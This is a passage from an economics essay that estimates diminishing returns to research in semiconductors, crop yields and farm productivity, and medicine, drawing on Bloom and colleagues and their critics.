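Transistors per chip is also a different measure from transistors per unit of area. According to the newsletter SemiAnalysis, density improved until about 2005 through Dennard scaling, a rule under which smaller transistors also use proportionally less power. SemiAnalysis attributes much of the progress from then until about 2020 to larger chips, usually with more processor cores. Some of the later growth in transistors per chip therefore came from using more silicon rather than from shrinking transistors. If density grew 25 percent a year from 2005 to 2014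 instead of 35 percent, the method based on falling research productivity gives a β of 0.23.

Measuring progress by transistor width, which shrinks at half the rate at which density rises, would give a β of 0.39 from the same history. The value of 0.2 therefore applies only to transistor counts and similar measures.

Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects to measuring chip progress in percentages. After 25 doublings, chips are over 30 million times as dense as in the early 1970s, so it argues that the next doubling should unsurprisingly take 25 times as many researchers as the first. These round figures imply a β of 0.19, practically the same as the baseline, so the disagreement is about what "harder" means. Progress became much easier in absolute terms. By the baseline figures, an effective researcher in 2014 added about 165,000 times as many transistors per chip each year as one in 1971.

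In their 2021 critique of the Bloom paper, Guzey and Rischel object to its focus on existing technologies. In Clancy's summary, they argue that progress comes mostly from inventing new kinds of technology. If they are right, the estimate for transistor counts would still hold, but it would be a poor guide to progress in computing. Clancy replies that broader measures, such as company sales, should capture new kinds of products, and that these measures also show research productivity falling.

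### Using the industry's productivity instead

Another measure of research output that doesn't rely on transistor counts is the chip industry's total factor productivity (TFP). In principle, it includes every improvement that customers value, along with cheaper manufacturing. It also includes savings from larger production volumes, though these savings don't always result from research.

The effect on β depends on how fast TFP grows. If effort rose 6.8 percent a year and TFP grew 17 percent (an assumed rate), β would be 0.4, twice the baseline. Using any other output measure that grows more slowly than 35 percent a year would also raise β.

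Measuring the industry's TFP requires a price index that accounts for improvements in chip quality. If a new chip costs the same as last year's but does twice as much, its price per unit of performance has halved, and an index that omits this change will understate output. In a 2026 working paper for the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, Atalay, Hortaçsu and Kimmel argue that US producer price indexes omit important quality gains in high-tech manufactured goods. When they corrected TFP for these gains, the measured link between industries' past innovation and their later productivity growth became stronger. If official indexes also omit quality gains in chips, estimates of β that rely on TFP calculated from those indexes are too high.

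In their critique, Guzey and Rischel entirely reject TFP as a measure of innovation. Unlike TFP, transistor counts require no price index, but they leave out everything else that chip customers pay for.

### Evidence since 2014

The original estimate ends just when people began to doubt the pace of Moore's law. The computer scientist David Patterson's view is that the law lasted through 2015 and then "ran out of gas", EEJournal reports. Experts disagree, and SemiAnalysis quotes forecasts that the law will continue, speed up or give way to a replacement.

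Even a sharp slowdown would change the long-run estimate only modestly. If transistor counts had grown 20 percent a year from 2014 to 2025 while research effort kept growing 6.8 percent, dividing effort growth by output growth for the whole period since 1971 would give a β of 0.21. The method based on falling research productivity would give 0.25. The first method would give 0.34 for the last 11 years alone. This recent figure would arguably matter more for predicting the next decade of chip research, although it could also reflect a temporary difficulty because the period is so short.

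A more recent estimate measures computing power per dollar instead of transistors per chip. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses a returns ratio of about 5.2 for computing hardware, with a range of 4.3 to 7.1. The figures come from a 2023 estimate by Davidson, based on data from 2006 to 2022 for graphics processors (GPUs), the main type of chip used for AI. With λ = 1, a ratio of 5.2 means a β of 0.19, with a range of 0.14 to 0.23.

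This estimate is very close to the baseline for transistor counts, even though it covers a different period and measures output differently. But computing also becomes cheaper as factories produce more chips, so research may not explain all of the fall in cost.

*GATE* sets λ to 0.4 instead of 1, which lowers β to 0.077 and leaves the returns ratio at 5.2. With this λ, a sudden doubling of effort would at first raise the rate of progress by 32 percent instead of 100 percent. The model also allows β to be about ten times higher or lower than its central value, a much wider margin than the range for the returns ratio suggests.

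Growth in the total supply of chips differs from growth in what each chip can do. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) cites an estimate that the total quantity of chips is growing about 3.3-fold a year. In *GATE*, computing power per dollar grows 27.5 percent a year. If both figures refer to computing power, better value per dollar accounts for only about a quarter of the total growth on a logarithmic scale, and higher spending on chips accounts for the rest. Using the total supply as A would therefore make chip research look far more productive than it is.

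## Crop yields and agricultural research

American yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years. Crop output is easy to measure. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence in Science* points out that corn has changed little in 150 years, so harvests a century apart can be compared without the quality adjustments that cars need. Research effort is harder to measure, and errors in measuring it change the estimate of β far more for slow-growing yields than for chips.

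### Four crops from 1969 to 2009

Bloom and colleagues use the average national yield per acre planted as the technology level A. They smooth each series with a Hodrick–Prescott filter, a standard way of fitting a trend to fluctuating data, because bad weather or pests can sharply reduce a single harvest. They then compare each year's research with the average growth of the smoothed yield over the next five years, so research in 1969 is compared with yield growth from 1969 to 1974.

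Research effort is public plus private US research spending divided by the graduate wage. The narrow definition covers only cross-breeding and genetic modification for seed efficiency, including work on insect resistance, herbicide tolerance and nutrient uptake. The wide definition adds crop protection and maintenance, such as new herbicides and pesticides. Both leave out research on machinery, farm management and the handling of crops after harvest.

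| Crop and definition | Rise in effort | Effort growth per year | Change in research productivity per year | β from research productivity | β from effort growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corn, narrow | 23.0-fold | 7.8% | −9.9% | 7.2 | 5.7 |
| Corn, wide | 5.3-fold | 4.2% | −6.2% | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| Soybeans, narrow | 23.4-fold | 7.9% | −7.3% | 6.3 | 6.8 |
| Soybeans, wide | 7.3-fold | 5.0% | −4.4% | 3.8 | 4.3 |
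| Cotton, narrow | 10.6-fold | 5.9% | −3.4% | 2.5 | 4.3 |
| Cotton, wide | 1.7-fold | 1.3% | +1.3% | −0.9 | 0.9 |
| Wheat, narrow | 6.1-fold | 4.5% | −6.1% | 6.8 | 5.0 |
| Wheat, wide | 2.0-fold | 1.7% | −3.3% | 3.7 | 1.9 |

All figures except those in the last column come from the 2017 working paper. The last column divides effort growth by yield growth, the other simple way to estimate β. Dividing the change in research productivity by the published β gives the implied yield growth, about 1.4 percent a year for corn and cotton, 1.2 percent for soybeans and 0.9 percent for wheat.

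For corn under the narrow definition, research effort rose 23-fold but research productivity fell 52-fold. Productivity fell by the larger factor because yield growth in the last five-year window was less than half that in the first. If yields had grown steadily at their average rate, β would be 7.8/1.375, or 5.7, instead of 7.2.

Cotton shows the opposite pattern. Under the wide definition, effort rose 1.7-fold while yield growth almost tripled, so research productivity rose 1.3 percent a year and β is −0.9. Taken literally, this means each improvement in cotton made the next one easier. But effort also grew 1.3 percent a year, and dividing that rate by yield growth gives +0.9.

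The sign of the cotton estimate therefore depends on yield growth in two short windows. The later window is near the end of the data, where a Hodrick–Prescott trend is least reliable. The positive value is easier to believe because it is based on average growth over 40 years, although it doesn't account for the speedup in cotton yield growth.

Across the four crops, the differences between the two methods largely cancel out. Under the narrow definition, β averages 5.7 with one method and 5.5 with the other. Under the wide definition, the averages are 2.8 and 2.5. Switching from the narrow to the wide definition therefore has a larger effect than switching methods, roughly halving β.

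The wide definition seems to suit yields per acre better. Breeding an insect-resistant plant counts as seed research, but developing an insecticide counts only under the wide definition. If companies moved money from insecticide research to seed research, effort under the narrow definition would rise even if the total stayed the same.

### Gaps in the spending data

No agency recorded research spending by crop and purpose throughout the period. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2019), in *Online Appendix to "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, explain how they filled the gaps. For private seed research, they had each crop's share of spending for only eight years between 1960 and 2001. For private crop protection research, they had no direct figures by crop, so they averaged three indirect measures, including each crop's share of sales of protection products.

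The data on public spending came from two series that overlap only in 1997, when the newer series was about 60 percent of the older one. The older figures, for 1969 and 1984, were scaled down by the same proportion. If the two series would have matched in 1969, the narrow measure understates public spending in that year by 40 percent. Correcting this would reduce effort growth by at most 1.3 percentage points a year and the β for corn by at most 0.9.

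The choice of deflator has a similar effect. Dividing spending by GDP per person instead of the graduate wage lowers the narrow estimate for corn from 7.2 to 6.3 and the wide estimate for cotton from −0.9 to −1.8.

Yields also depend on fertilizer. If fertilizer use was rising quickly in the early 1970s but not later, some of the early growth attributed to research came from fertilizer instead. Research productivity then appears to fall faster than it did, and the estimate of β is too high.

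### Farm productivity instead of yields

Agricultural TFP avoids this problem because it leaves out growth from using more fertilizer. Unlike yields per acre, it also includes savings on labor and other inputs. *Research Productivity and Output Growth in US Agriculture*, a review by economists at the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), attributes nearly all growth in American farm output over 70 years to productivity rather than greater use of inputs.

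The 2019 appendix reports two sets of estimates for agricultural TFP. The first uses a wage deflator that grows one percentage point faster than the graduate wage, and the second uses GDP per person as the deflator. Removing the extra point from the first set gives estimates for the graduate wage itself. On that basis, research productivity fell about 3.7 percent a year with US research from 1970 to 2007, which makes β about 2.2. With global research from 1980 to 2010, it fell about 5.5 percent a year, which makes β about 3.3.

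One reason to prefer the global count is that American farmers benefit from research done elsewhere. According to the OECD book, the US accounts for only 25 percent of public agricultural research in high-income countries. But the global count also includes research on crops and growing conditions that have little to do with American farms, so the global estimate could be too high if that research grew faster than the rest.

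The US estimate also depends heavily on the method. Moser, an economic historian, reports that effective agricultural research in the Bloom team's data roughly doubled between 1970 and 2007, growing 1.9 percent a year. Farm TFP grew about 1.7 percent a year, so dividing effort growth by TFP growth gives a β of 1.1, half the estimate based on research productivity. The rest of the fall in research productivity comes from slower TFP growth at the end of the period.

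### Research as a stock that wears out

The most detailed objection to these estimates comes from two agricultural economists, Alston and Pardey (2022), in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?* They accept that research effort has risen enormously relative to productivity growth. When they repeated the calculation for the whole US economy with their own data, they found that productivity growth per unit of research fell 38-fold between 1935 and 2005. But they deny that this shows a fall in researchers' productivity.

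They first object that the idea production function assumes research raises productivity immediately and permanently. Breeders need years to develop a new variety, farmers take more years to adopt it, and later varieties then replace it. *Research Lags Revisited*, a study of US agriculture, describes similarly long delays for tractors and other machinery.

Studies of farm research therefore usually relate productivity to a stock of knowledge, K, built up from past spending R:

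TFP = c × K^ε

K = w₁ × R one year ago + w₂ × R two years ago + …

The weights w show how much a dollar of research adds to usable knowledge a given number of years after it is spent. They start near zero, rise as farmers adopt the results and then fall. In one common version they return to zero after 35 years, and in another after 50. Economists usually use the same weights for every year's research, which Alston and Pardey describe as assuming constant research productivity.

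Knowledge also loses its usefulness when pests and diseases evolve or the climate changes. Research that only prevents yields from falling is called maintenance research. Suppose a stock of knowledge worth $1 billion loses 10 percent of its value each year. Research that adds $100 million worth of knowledge a year then only keeps the stock constant. Productivity stops growing, even though every dollar of research spending adds as much knowledge as before.

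For productivity to keep growing, research has to grow too. If ε is 0.3 and research spending grows 5 percent a year in real terms, the stock eventually grows 5 percent a year and TFP grows 1.5 percent. Bloom and colleagues' calculation would show research productivity falling 5 percent a year and a β of 3.3. Yet the weights in this example never change, and each dollar of research always adds the same amount to the stock, so Alston and Pardey argue that more effort per unit of growth is not evidence that researchers have become less productive.

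### Where the diminishing returns went

Bloom and his coauthors could reply that the stock model also has diminishing returns, through the exponent ε. If K doubles, another dollar of knowledge raises TFP by only half the percentage it did before. In steady growth, the model gives the same relationship between research and productivity as an idea production function with λ = 1 and β = 1/ε.

Wang, Alston and Pardey estimated an ε of 0.31 in their preferred model of public farm research, which implies a β of about 3.3, the same as the estimate based on agricultural TFP and global research. Their equation also includes a time trend that adds 0.8 percent a year to productivity. If some of that growth came from private or foreign research, the ε for all research combined is higher than 0.31 and the implied β is lower.

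The two sides therefore disagree mostly about what "research productivity" means. The stock model has more pessimistic implications for how much research is needed to keep farm productivity growing. With constant research and no separate time trend, it predicts that growth will stop, while the idea production function predicts only that growth will slow.

Alston and Pardey also present a statistical test. When Wang and her coauthors fitted a model in which research has immediate and permanent effects, more research appeared to lower productivity, which makes no sense. But that model makes productivity growth proportional to research spending, so it assumes β is zero. Bloom and colleagues tested this assumption and rejected it, and the model's failure supports their conclusion.

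Allowing for long delays can even raise β. By Alston and Pardey's figures, the stock of wheat-breeding knowledge grew from $22 million in 1970 to $106 million in 2017, or 3.3 percent a year. It grew much faster than yearly spending because spending before 1970 had been very low. If wheat yields grew 0.9 percent a year over that period, using this stock to measure effort gives a β of 3.7.

### How much maintenance could explain

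Maintenance is a stronger objection because yields measure only the net result of research. If pests would have reduced yields by 1 percent a year and yields instead rose by 1 percent, research contributed 2 percent. Ignoring a constant loss makes the estimate of β too high. For maintenance to explain the whole fall in research productivity, however, losses would have had to grow along with research effort.

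Under the wide definition, research effort on corn was 5.3 times as high in 2009 as in 1969. At constant research productivity, this should have raised yield growth from 1.4 percent a year to 7.4 percent. For productivity to have stayed constant, pests, diseases and other changes would have to have been reducing yields by about 6 percent a year by 2009, enough to cut them almost in half within ten years if research stopped. Under the narrow definition, the annual loss would have to be about 31 percent. Maintenance research, which offsets such losses, can explain part of the increases in effort, but surely not all of them.

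The explanation is much more plausible for wheat. Effort only doubled under the wide definition, so losses of about 1 percent a year would be enough if yield growth had stayed constant, or about 2 percent given that it slowed. Alston and Pardey cite work by Olmstead and Rhode on the period from 1800 to 1940, when American wheat farming moved north and west and met new pests and diseases. Farmers needed a steady stream of new varieties just to keep yields level.

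### New wheat varieties and the number of breeders

Alston and Pardey also measured the output of wheat breeders more directly, by counting varieties. American farmers planted 33 named wheat varieties in 1919 and 186 in 2019. About four new varieties came into use each year in the first decade, 20 to 30 a year between 1985 and 2004, and about 70 a year by the mid-2010s. Farmers also replaced varieties sooner. The average age of the varieties in use, weighted by area, fell from 36.4 years in 1919 to 9.3 years in 2019.

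New varieties per dollar of accumulated research fell until the early 1990s, leveled off and then rose after about 2000. Applications for plant variety protection, a limited form of patent, show no initial decline, then a rise from the early 1990s. Alston and Pardey conclude that the productivity of wheat research has not been falling over the past 20 to 30 years.

This shows that breeders became better at producing varieties, but the amount of progress each variety represents can vary. If the number of new varieties more than doubles while yield growth slows, the average variety adds less to the national yield. New varieties were still useful when they replaced lost resistance or suited small areas with particular growing conditions. But a count of varieties doesn't measure how much research it takes to raise yields by another percent.

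The figures on breeders are a more serious challenge to the estimates for wheat. In Alston and Pardey's data, the number of scientists breeding wheat stayed at roughly 200 from 1970 onward. Real spending rose from less than $100 million a year in the early 1970s to a peak of $189 million in 2012, then fell to about $135 million in the late 2010s. By contrast, Bloom and colleagues report a 6.1-fold rise in wheat seed research between 1969 and 2009.

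The two teams must be counting different spending, because different deflators cannot explain this gap. The research price index that Alston and Pardey use should make effort appear to grow faster than a wage deflator would. Both teams had to estimate private research spending indirectly. Alston and Pardey assume that wheat's share of private research follows its share of the value of farm output, and that private firms spend as much per scientist as public institutions do.

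If the number of wheat breeders stayed constant, β would be much lower than 5.0 or 6.8. Alston and Pardey describe wheat yields as growing by roughly the same number of bushels per acre each year. If a constant number of researchers produces constant absolute gains, β is exactly 1. This disagreement over the data changes the estimate for wheat more than the choice between measuring research as a yearly flow or as a stock.

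### Slower growth but high returns

Other studies confirm that farm productivity growth has slowed. Moser cites work by Andersen and colleagues, who found that US farm productivity grew 1.16 percent a year from 1990 to 2007, compared with 1.42 percent a year from 1910 to 2007. Yields of major crops grew 1.17 percent a year from 1990 to 2009, down from 1.81 percent a year from 1936 to 1990.

Yield growth has also slowed outside the United States. Alston et al. (2009) found that worldwide yields of corn, wheat, rice and soybeans all grew more slowly after 1990 than before, in both rich and poor countries. The slowdown was especially common among the ten largest producers of each crop.

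These figures do not show how much of the slowdown came from ideas getting harder to find. *Unpacking the Agricultural Black Box* (Pardey and Alston, 2024) examines three explanations for the US slowdown: changes in the growth of the knowledge stock, the end of a wave of major inventions, and the near-completion of agriculture's shift to fewer, larger and more specialized farms. If slower growth of the knowledge stock is the main cause, productivity growth could recover after research spending does, but only after a long delay. USDA ERS's *Agricultural Research and Productivity* describes projections in which cuts in public research reduce productivity growth much more in the long run than at first, and growth takes time to resume even if funding recovers.

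Agricultural research still earns high returns despite the slowdown. Rao, Hurley and Pardey reviewed 492 studies with 3,426 estimates of its rate of return and found that recent returns appeared as high as ever.

High returns are compatible with a large β because the value of a given percentage improvement depends on the size of the sector. If farms produce $100 billion worth of crops a year, a 1 percent gain in productivity is worth about $1 billion a year. If output doubles to $200 billion, the same percentage gain is worth $2 billion, so the research needed for it could cost twice as much without lowering the rate of return.

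## Death rates, new drugs and medical research

Medicine has no output as simple as bushels per acre, so Bloom and colleagues measure its progress by the number of new drugs that reach the American market and by the years of life people gain when a disease kills fewer of them. Because both are absolute amounts rather than growth rates, they can be used to check the objection that research only seems to get harder because economists measure progress in percentages.

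### New drugs per researcher

A new molecular entity is a drug whose active ingredients the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has never approved before. These drugs include nearly every important drug of the past 50 years, but not aspirin or morphine, which predate the FDA. Bloom and his coauthors divide yearly approvals by the number of effective researchers, which they calculate from the research spending of companies in PhRMA, the American drug industry's trade association.

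From 1970 to 2015, research effort grew 6.0 percent a year and drug approvals per effective researcher fell 3.5 percent a year. In the appendix to the published article, Bloom and colleagues use other deflators and estimate a fall of about 2.5 percent a year.

The estimated decline in research productivity depends more on the end date than on the deflator. Productivity fell 11-fold between 1970 and 2007, or 6.5 percent a year. It then partly recovered, so the total decline by 2014 was only 5-fold. The working paper also mentions a 9-fold rise in effort, which fits growth of 6.0 percent a year only if the period ends in 2007. Growth at that rate through 2015 would have raised effort about 15-fold.

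A count of new drugs gives a breakthrough and a marginal improvement the same weight, although only two or three of each year's new drugs become commercial successes. If the average new drug now does more for patients than one did in 1970, the count exaggerates the decline.

Economists also disagree about why approvals per researcher fell. Durvasula, Eyuboglu and Ritzwoller (2024), in *Counting Clinical Trials*, list several possible explanations from earlier work, including stricter regulation, poor incentives for managers and companies having already found the drugs that were easiest to test. Only the last is diminishing returns in the sense of β. Companies may also increasingly repeat each other's failures, a suggestion Bloom and his coauthors attribute to Akcigit and Liu. That would be a reason for λ to be below 1.

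### Spending per drug since 2010

In 2012, Scannell and colleagues named the decline Eroom's law, from "Moore" spelled backward. According to a summary by Durvasula and colleagues, Scannell's group estimated that the drug industry's productivity had halved roughly every decade since 1950. That is a fall of about 6.9 percent a year, close to the 6.5 percent for 1970 to 2007.

The decline has been slower since then. Deloitte's *Sixteen Years of Watching the Needle Move* puts the world's largest drug companies' average cost of bringing a late-stage drug from discovery to launch at $1.19 billion in 2010, nearly $2 billion in 2019 and $2.67 billion in 2025. A billion dollars therefore paid for 0.84 drugs in 2010 and 0.37 in 2025, a 2.2-fold fall. Halving every decade would have meant a 2.8-fold fall over those 15 years. Adjusting for inflation would make the actual fall smaller still.

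Deloitte's estimate of the cost per drug rose 5.4 percent a year in current dollars. If graduate wages grew 3 percent a year, the number of effective researchers per drug rose 2.4 percent a year, doubling in about 29 years. Deloitte attributes the rising cost mainly to more complicated trials and patients who are harder to recruit, not to inflation. But at that rate of wage growth, higher pay would account for slightly more than half of the increase.

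Durvasula and her coauthors doubt that productivity has declined since 2010. They trained a language model to identify drug trial reports among the abstracts in PubMed, the main index of biomedical literature. The model, which had error rates below 5 percent, found about 150,000 such reports from 2010 to 2022, and the yearly number barely changed. They combine this with a 2024 study by Sertkaya and colleagues, which found that the cost of trials and of drug development stayed roughly constant between 2000 and 2018. If companies ran the same number of trials at the same cost and received about as many approvals, research productivity did not fall.

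The sources disagree mostly about cost, which rose by about two thirds between 2010 and 2019 in Deloitte's figures. Sertkaya and colleagues used FDA records and contracts with the hospitals and clinics that run trials, while Deloitte follows a small group of large companies that buy many of their late-stage drugs from smaller ones. Neither source settles the matter. Durvasula and her coauthors conclude only that the data cannot rule out constant productivity, not that productivity was constant. Most of this evidence would fit a decline in productivity of between zero and 2.4 percent a year since 2010, and even 2.4 percent is well below the rate of decline before 2007.

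Total spending has recently stopped rising at some large companies. BioSpace's *Pharma R&D Spend Drops 3.6% as Pipeline Prioritizations Take Shape* reports an 11 percent drop at Bristol Myers Squibb in 2025, to $9.95 billion. The company attributes this partly to lower impairment charges, which can arise when it writes off failed programs. To that extent, reported spending fell without any reduction in lab work, so dividing approvals by spending would show a productivity gain that did not happen.

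A higher success rate would lower the cost per drug, because companies also pay for the drugs that fail. In its 2026 report on drug research, the IQVIA Institute finds early evidence that programs using AI succeed more often at smaller companies. Deloitte expects AI to matter but notes that every technology singled out in earlier editions of its report took longer to improve efficiency than optimists expected.

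Financial returns are a poor substitute for a count of drugs. Deloitte estimates that the average return on late-stage drugs fell from 10.1 percent in 2010 to 1.2 percent in 2022, then recovered to 7.0 percent in 2025. Without GLP-1 therapies, the new obesity and diabetes drugs, the 2025 figure would be 2.9 percent, so the recovery reflects the size of one market more than any general change in how hard drugs are to find.

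### How to calculate years of life saved

To get closer to what patients gain, Bloom and his coauthors calculate how much a fall in one disease's death rate adds to life expectancy. Suppose a person faces a constant yearly risk δ₁ of dying from the disease and δ₂ of dying from anything else. Life expectancy is then 1/(δ₁ + δ₂). If the two risks are 0.2 percent and 0.8 percent, the person can expect another 100 years. Cutting the disease's risk by 2 percent, from 0.2 to 0.196 percent, raises this to 100.4 years. Multiplying three numbers gives the same gain:

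years of life saved per person = share of deaths from the disease × years lost per death × percentage fall in its death rate

Here that is 0.2 × 100 × 0.02, or 0.4 years. Each death means the loss of 100 expected years of life only because the risks in this example never rise with age. Vaupel and Canudas-Romo showed that the formula also works with many causes of death and risks that vary by age, apart from an additional term that is often small.

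Real cancer patients are mostly older and lose fewer years. The think tank ITIF (2026) cites an estimate that eliminating American cancer deaths would avert 30.7 million deaths over 35 years and save 380 million years of life, about 12.4 years per death. Cancer causes roughly a fifth of American deaths, so a 2 percent fall in its death rate would save 0.2 × 12.4 × 0.02 = 0.05 years per person, or 50 years per 1,000 people. These gains are spread over people's whole lives and depend on the lower death rate lasting. Bloom and his coauthors calculate a similar figure for cancer in the 2000s, about 60 years per 1,000 people.

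Because of the formula's first term, if heart disease fell from 40 percent of deaths to 20 percent, the same percentage fall in its death rate would save half as many years as before. Measured progress against a disease can therefore slow just because earlier research succeeded, and cancer becomes more important when fewer people die of heart attacks.

### Cancer and heart disease

Bloom and his coauthors calculate the cancer death rate from the share of patients aged 50 and over who survive five years after diagnosis. For heart disease, where much of the improvement came from people never falling ill, they use deaths per head of population at ages 55 to 64.

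Research spending is hard to divide among diseases, so the number of papers on each disease serves as the measure of research input. The broad measure includes every publication that PubMed files under the disease, and the narrow measure includes only those it labels as clinical trials. Economists more often treat papers as an output of research.

| Disease and measure of effort | Rise in effort | Fall in research productivity | Yearly fall |
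|---|---|---|---|
| All cancers, publications | 3.5-fold | 1.2-fold | 0.6% |
| All cancers, trials | 14.1-fold | 4.8-fold | 5.1% |
| Breast cancer, publications | 5.9-fold | 8.2-fold | 6.8% |
| Breast cancer, trials | 16.3-fold | 22.6-fold | 10.1% |
| Heart disease, publications | 5.1-fold | 5.3-fold | 3.9% |
| Heart disease, trials | 24.2-fold | 25.3-fold | 7.5% |

The yearly rates are calculated from the total changes over 31 years for cancer (1975 to 2006) and 43 years for heart disease (1968 to 2011). Two of the cancer rates differ between tables in the 2017 working paper. The summary table gives a yearly fall of 5.7 percent for all cancers when research is measured by trials, and 6.1 percent for breast cancer when it is measured by publications. The medical table gives 5.1 and 6.8 percent, which match the total changes. For heart disease, both tables give 3.7 and 7.2 percent, slightly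 less than the total changes imply.

Dividing the rise in effort by the fall in research productivity gives the change in output. Yearly gains against all cancers almost tripled between 1975 and 2006. Gains against breast cancer fell by more than a quarter, and those against heart disease were almost unchanged. When effort is measured by publications, research productivity for all cancers fell only 1.2-fold because papers and yearly gains both increased greatly.

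The measured rate of decline also depends on starting in 1975, when measured gains were small. The years of life saved from all cancers peaked around 1990 at more than 100 per 1,000 people. Research productivity rose until the mid-1980s and then fell, both for all cancers and for breast cancer. For each published cancer trial, more than 8 years of life were saved per 100,000 people in 1985, but just over one in 2006. This figure fell by roughly 10 percent a year, twice the rate measured from 1975. For breast cancer, it fell from around 16 years per trial to less than one.

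Bloom and his coauthors suggest that ideas in some fields may become easier to find at first and harder later. No single positive β can describe such a history. Clancy notes that the periods of constant or rising returns in the health data come mostly before 1990.

A lower return per trial can still be large. In a country of 300 million people, a gain of one year of life per 100,000 people is 3,000 years of life for each published trial, if research accounts for the whole gain.

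### Why there is no β for medicine

The summary table in the working paper has no β for any medical measure, because β compares a fall in research productivity with a growth rate, and life expectancy has not grown exponentially. American life expectancy at birth rose by about 3.8 years per decade in the first half of the 20th century and by about 1.8 years per decade from 1950 to the early 2010s. Life expectancy at 65 rose by 0.9 years per decade in the later period. Oeppen and Vaupel found that the life expectancy of women in the world's longest-lived country had risen by 2.4 years per decade ever since 1840.

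When life expectancy keeps rising by the same number of years, its percentage growth shrinks. Bloom and his coauthors treat this constant gain in years as the medical counterpart of steady income growth, and ask whether a constant number of researchers could sustain it.

One can still calculate a β, but the choice of units determines its value. Suppose the years of life gained per researcher fall 4 percent a year, about as fast as for heart disease publications. The table uses a life expectancy of 75 years at birth and 17 years at age 65.

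| Measure of progress | Yearly progress | β |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage growth of life expectancy at birth | 0.24% | 18 |
| Percentage growth of life expectancy at 65 | 0.53% | 8.5 |
| Years added to life expectancy at birth | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| Months added to life expectancy at birth | 2.16 | 0.019 |

All four rows describe the same medical history. In the first two, research productivity falls slightly faster than 4 percent a year, because each added year is a smaller percentage of a longer life. In the last two, each added year or month counts as a proportional step, so β is the rate at which research productivity falls per year or month gained.

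Counts of new drugs have a similar problem, because if A is the number of drugs available, its growth rate depends on how many old remedies are included in the initial stock. With 25 approvals a year for 45 years, and approvals per researcher falling 3.5 percent a year, β is 2.3 if the initial stock is 500 drugs and 3.8 if it is 1,500.

Some conclusions do not require an exact β. When the same number of researchers produce fewer new drugs or add fewer years of life than before, absolute gains have become harder to achieve, not just percentage gains. If advancing technology is the cause and λ = 1, β must be above 1 when A is the number of drugs or life expectancy.

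The heart disease figures also show directly how fast research grew while the rate of progress stayed steady. Output in 2011 was about the same as in 1968, while publications rose 5.1-fold, doubling about every 18 years, and trials doubled about every nine years. Without a meaningful β, these historical rates cannot show how much faster progress would have been if research had grown faster.

### Earlier diagnosis and fewer smokers

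Five-year survival can improve without anyone living longer. A woman who dies of cancer at 70 counts as a five-year survivor if doctors find the tumor when she is 64, but not if they find it when she is 67. Screening also finds tumors that would never have caused harm, and people with these nearly always survive five years.

Even a few such diagnoses can distort the estimates badly. Suppose 50 of every 100 patients survive five years, and screening then adds 20 people with harmless tumors. Survival rises from 50 percent to 70 out of 120, or 58 percent. Bloom and his coauthors convert survival into a mortality rate by taking its negative logarithm. In this case that rate falls by 22 percent, although nobody has avoided death. If the change took ten years, the formula would show about 62 years of life saved per 1,000 people each year, as much as the entire measured gain from cancer research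 in the 2000s.

Mammography spread through the United States in the 1980s, followed by blood tests for prostate cancer around 1990. Screening may therefore explain some of the peak in measured gains around that time. If so, research productivity rose less before the peak, and fell less after it, than the estimates suggest. The estimates for heart disease are more reliable because they use deaths per head of population, which do not depend on the date of diagnosis.

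Deaths per head also fall when people stop smoking. If declining smoking produced a third of the yearly gains against heart disease in 1968 and a tenth in 2011, removing its contribution would reduce the fall in research productivity, measured using publications, from 5.3-fold to about 3.9-fold. If it instead produced a larger share of the gains in 2011 than in 1968, the true fall would be larger than the estimate. Removing the whole contribution would go too far, because some of the credit for fewer smokers belongs to the medical research that showed smoking was dangerous.

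For cancer, the measure leaves out most prevention. A vaccine that stops people from getting cancer saves lives but does not help anyone survive five years after a diagnosis. A fall in smoking can still raise average survival across all cancers, even when treatment stays the same, because lung cancer is unusually deadly and would make up a smaller share of cases.

### Papers as a measure of effort

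The number of papers can grow even when the amount of research does not. Durvasula and her coauthors found that the number of papers citing clinical trials nearly doubled in about a decade while the number of trials stayed flat. They read 100 of the citing papers from 2013 and 100 from 2019. Reviews of existing studies were 30 percent more common in the later sample, while observational studies barely changed, from 31 to 30. These samples are small, but PubMed's labels also show a 59 percent rise in reviews and meta-analyses (statistical summaries of earlier studies) among the citing papers.

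If the same thing happened in earlier decades, publication counts overstate the growth of effort. For all cancers, a modest correction would remove the decline in research productivity, which would have been constant if the share of papers representing real research had fallen from 100 percent in 1975 to 83 percent in 2006. For heart disease the share would have had to fall to 19 percent by 2011, and for breast cancer to 12 percent by 2006, which is much harder to believe.

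Trial counts have a different weakness. Among cancer publications, the share labeled as trials quadrupled between 1975 and 2006. This could reflect a real shift toward testing treatments on patients, a change in labeling or both, but it does not mean that total cancer research grew 14-fold. PubMed also labeled 19,937 records "clinical trial" in 2005 but only 7,518 in 2006, apparently because it began to use more specific labels such as "randomized controlled trial." A count based only on the old label would miss much of the research in 2006, the last year of the cancer estimates, and would make the fall in productivity look too small.

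Durvasula and her coauthors say that such classification errors account for the growth in trials that Bloom and his coauthors reported for recent years. But their new count starts only in 2010, so it cannot replace the figures behind the cancer estimates and barely overlaps with those for heart disease.

Neither measure accounts for the cost of a paper. If trials have become larger, counting them understates the growth of research effort, which would at least partly offset the errors that overstate it.

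### Does more research on a cancer lead to fewer deaths?

Cancer survival might have improved for reasons that have little to do with research. To check this, Lichtenberg compares types of cancer in *The impact of biomedical innovation on cancer mortality*, testing whether those that received more new medical ideas also had larger gains in survival and larger falls in mortality. He controls for changes in the number of people diagnosed and in their characteristics, which reduces the influence of smoking and screening. The comparison also excludes the effect of anything that improves survival equally for all cancers.

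Five-year survival rose more for cancers whose research articles from 12 to 24 years earlier contained more novel ideas. Increasing novelty may explain about 70 percent of the rise in survival between 1994 and 2008. Bloom and his coauthors also cite a study by Lichtenberg, covering 1999 to 2013, that links the number of publications on a type of cancer to later mortality and years of life saved.

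These results support the assumption that medical research saves lives, but they do not measure diminishing returns. A regression that gives each publication the same effect in every year cannot show whether that effect has shrunk. Crediting research with only 70 percent of the gains would not change the rate of decline unless that share changed over time.

The delay could matter more if publications grew at a different rate in earlier decades. With an 18-year lag, the research behind the gains of 1975 to 2006 appeared between 1957 and 1988.

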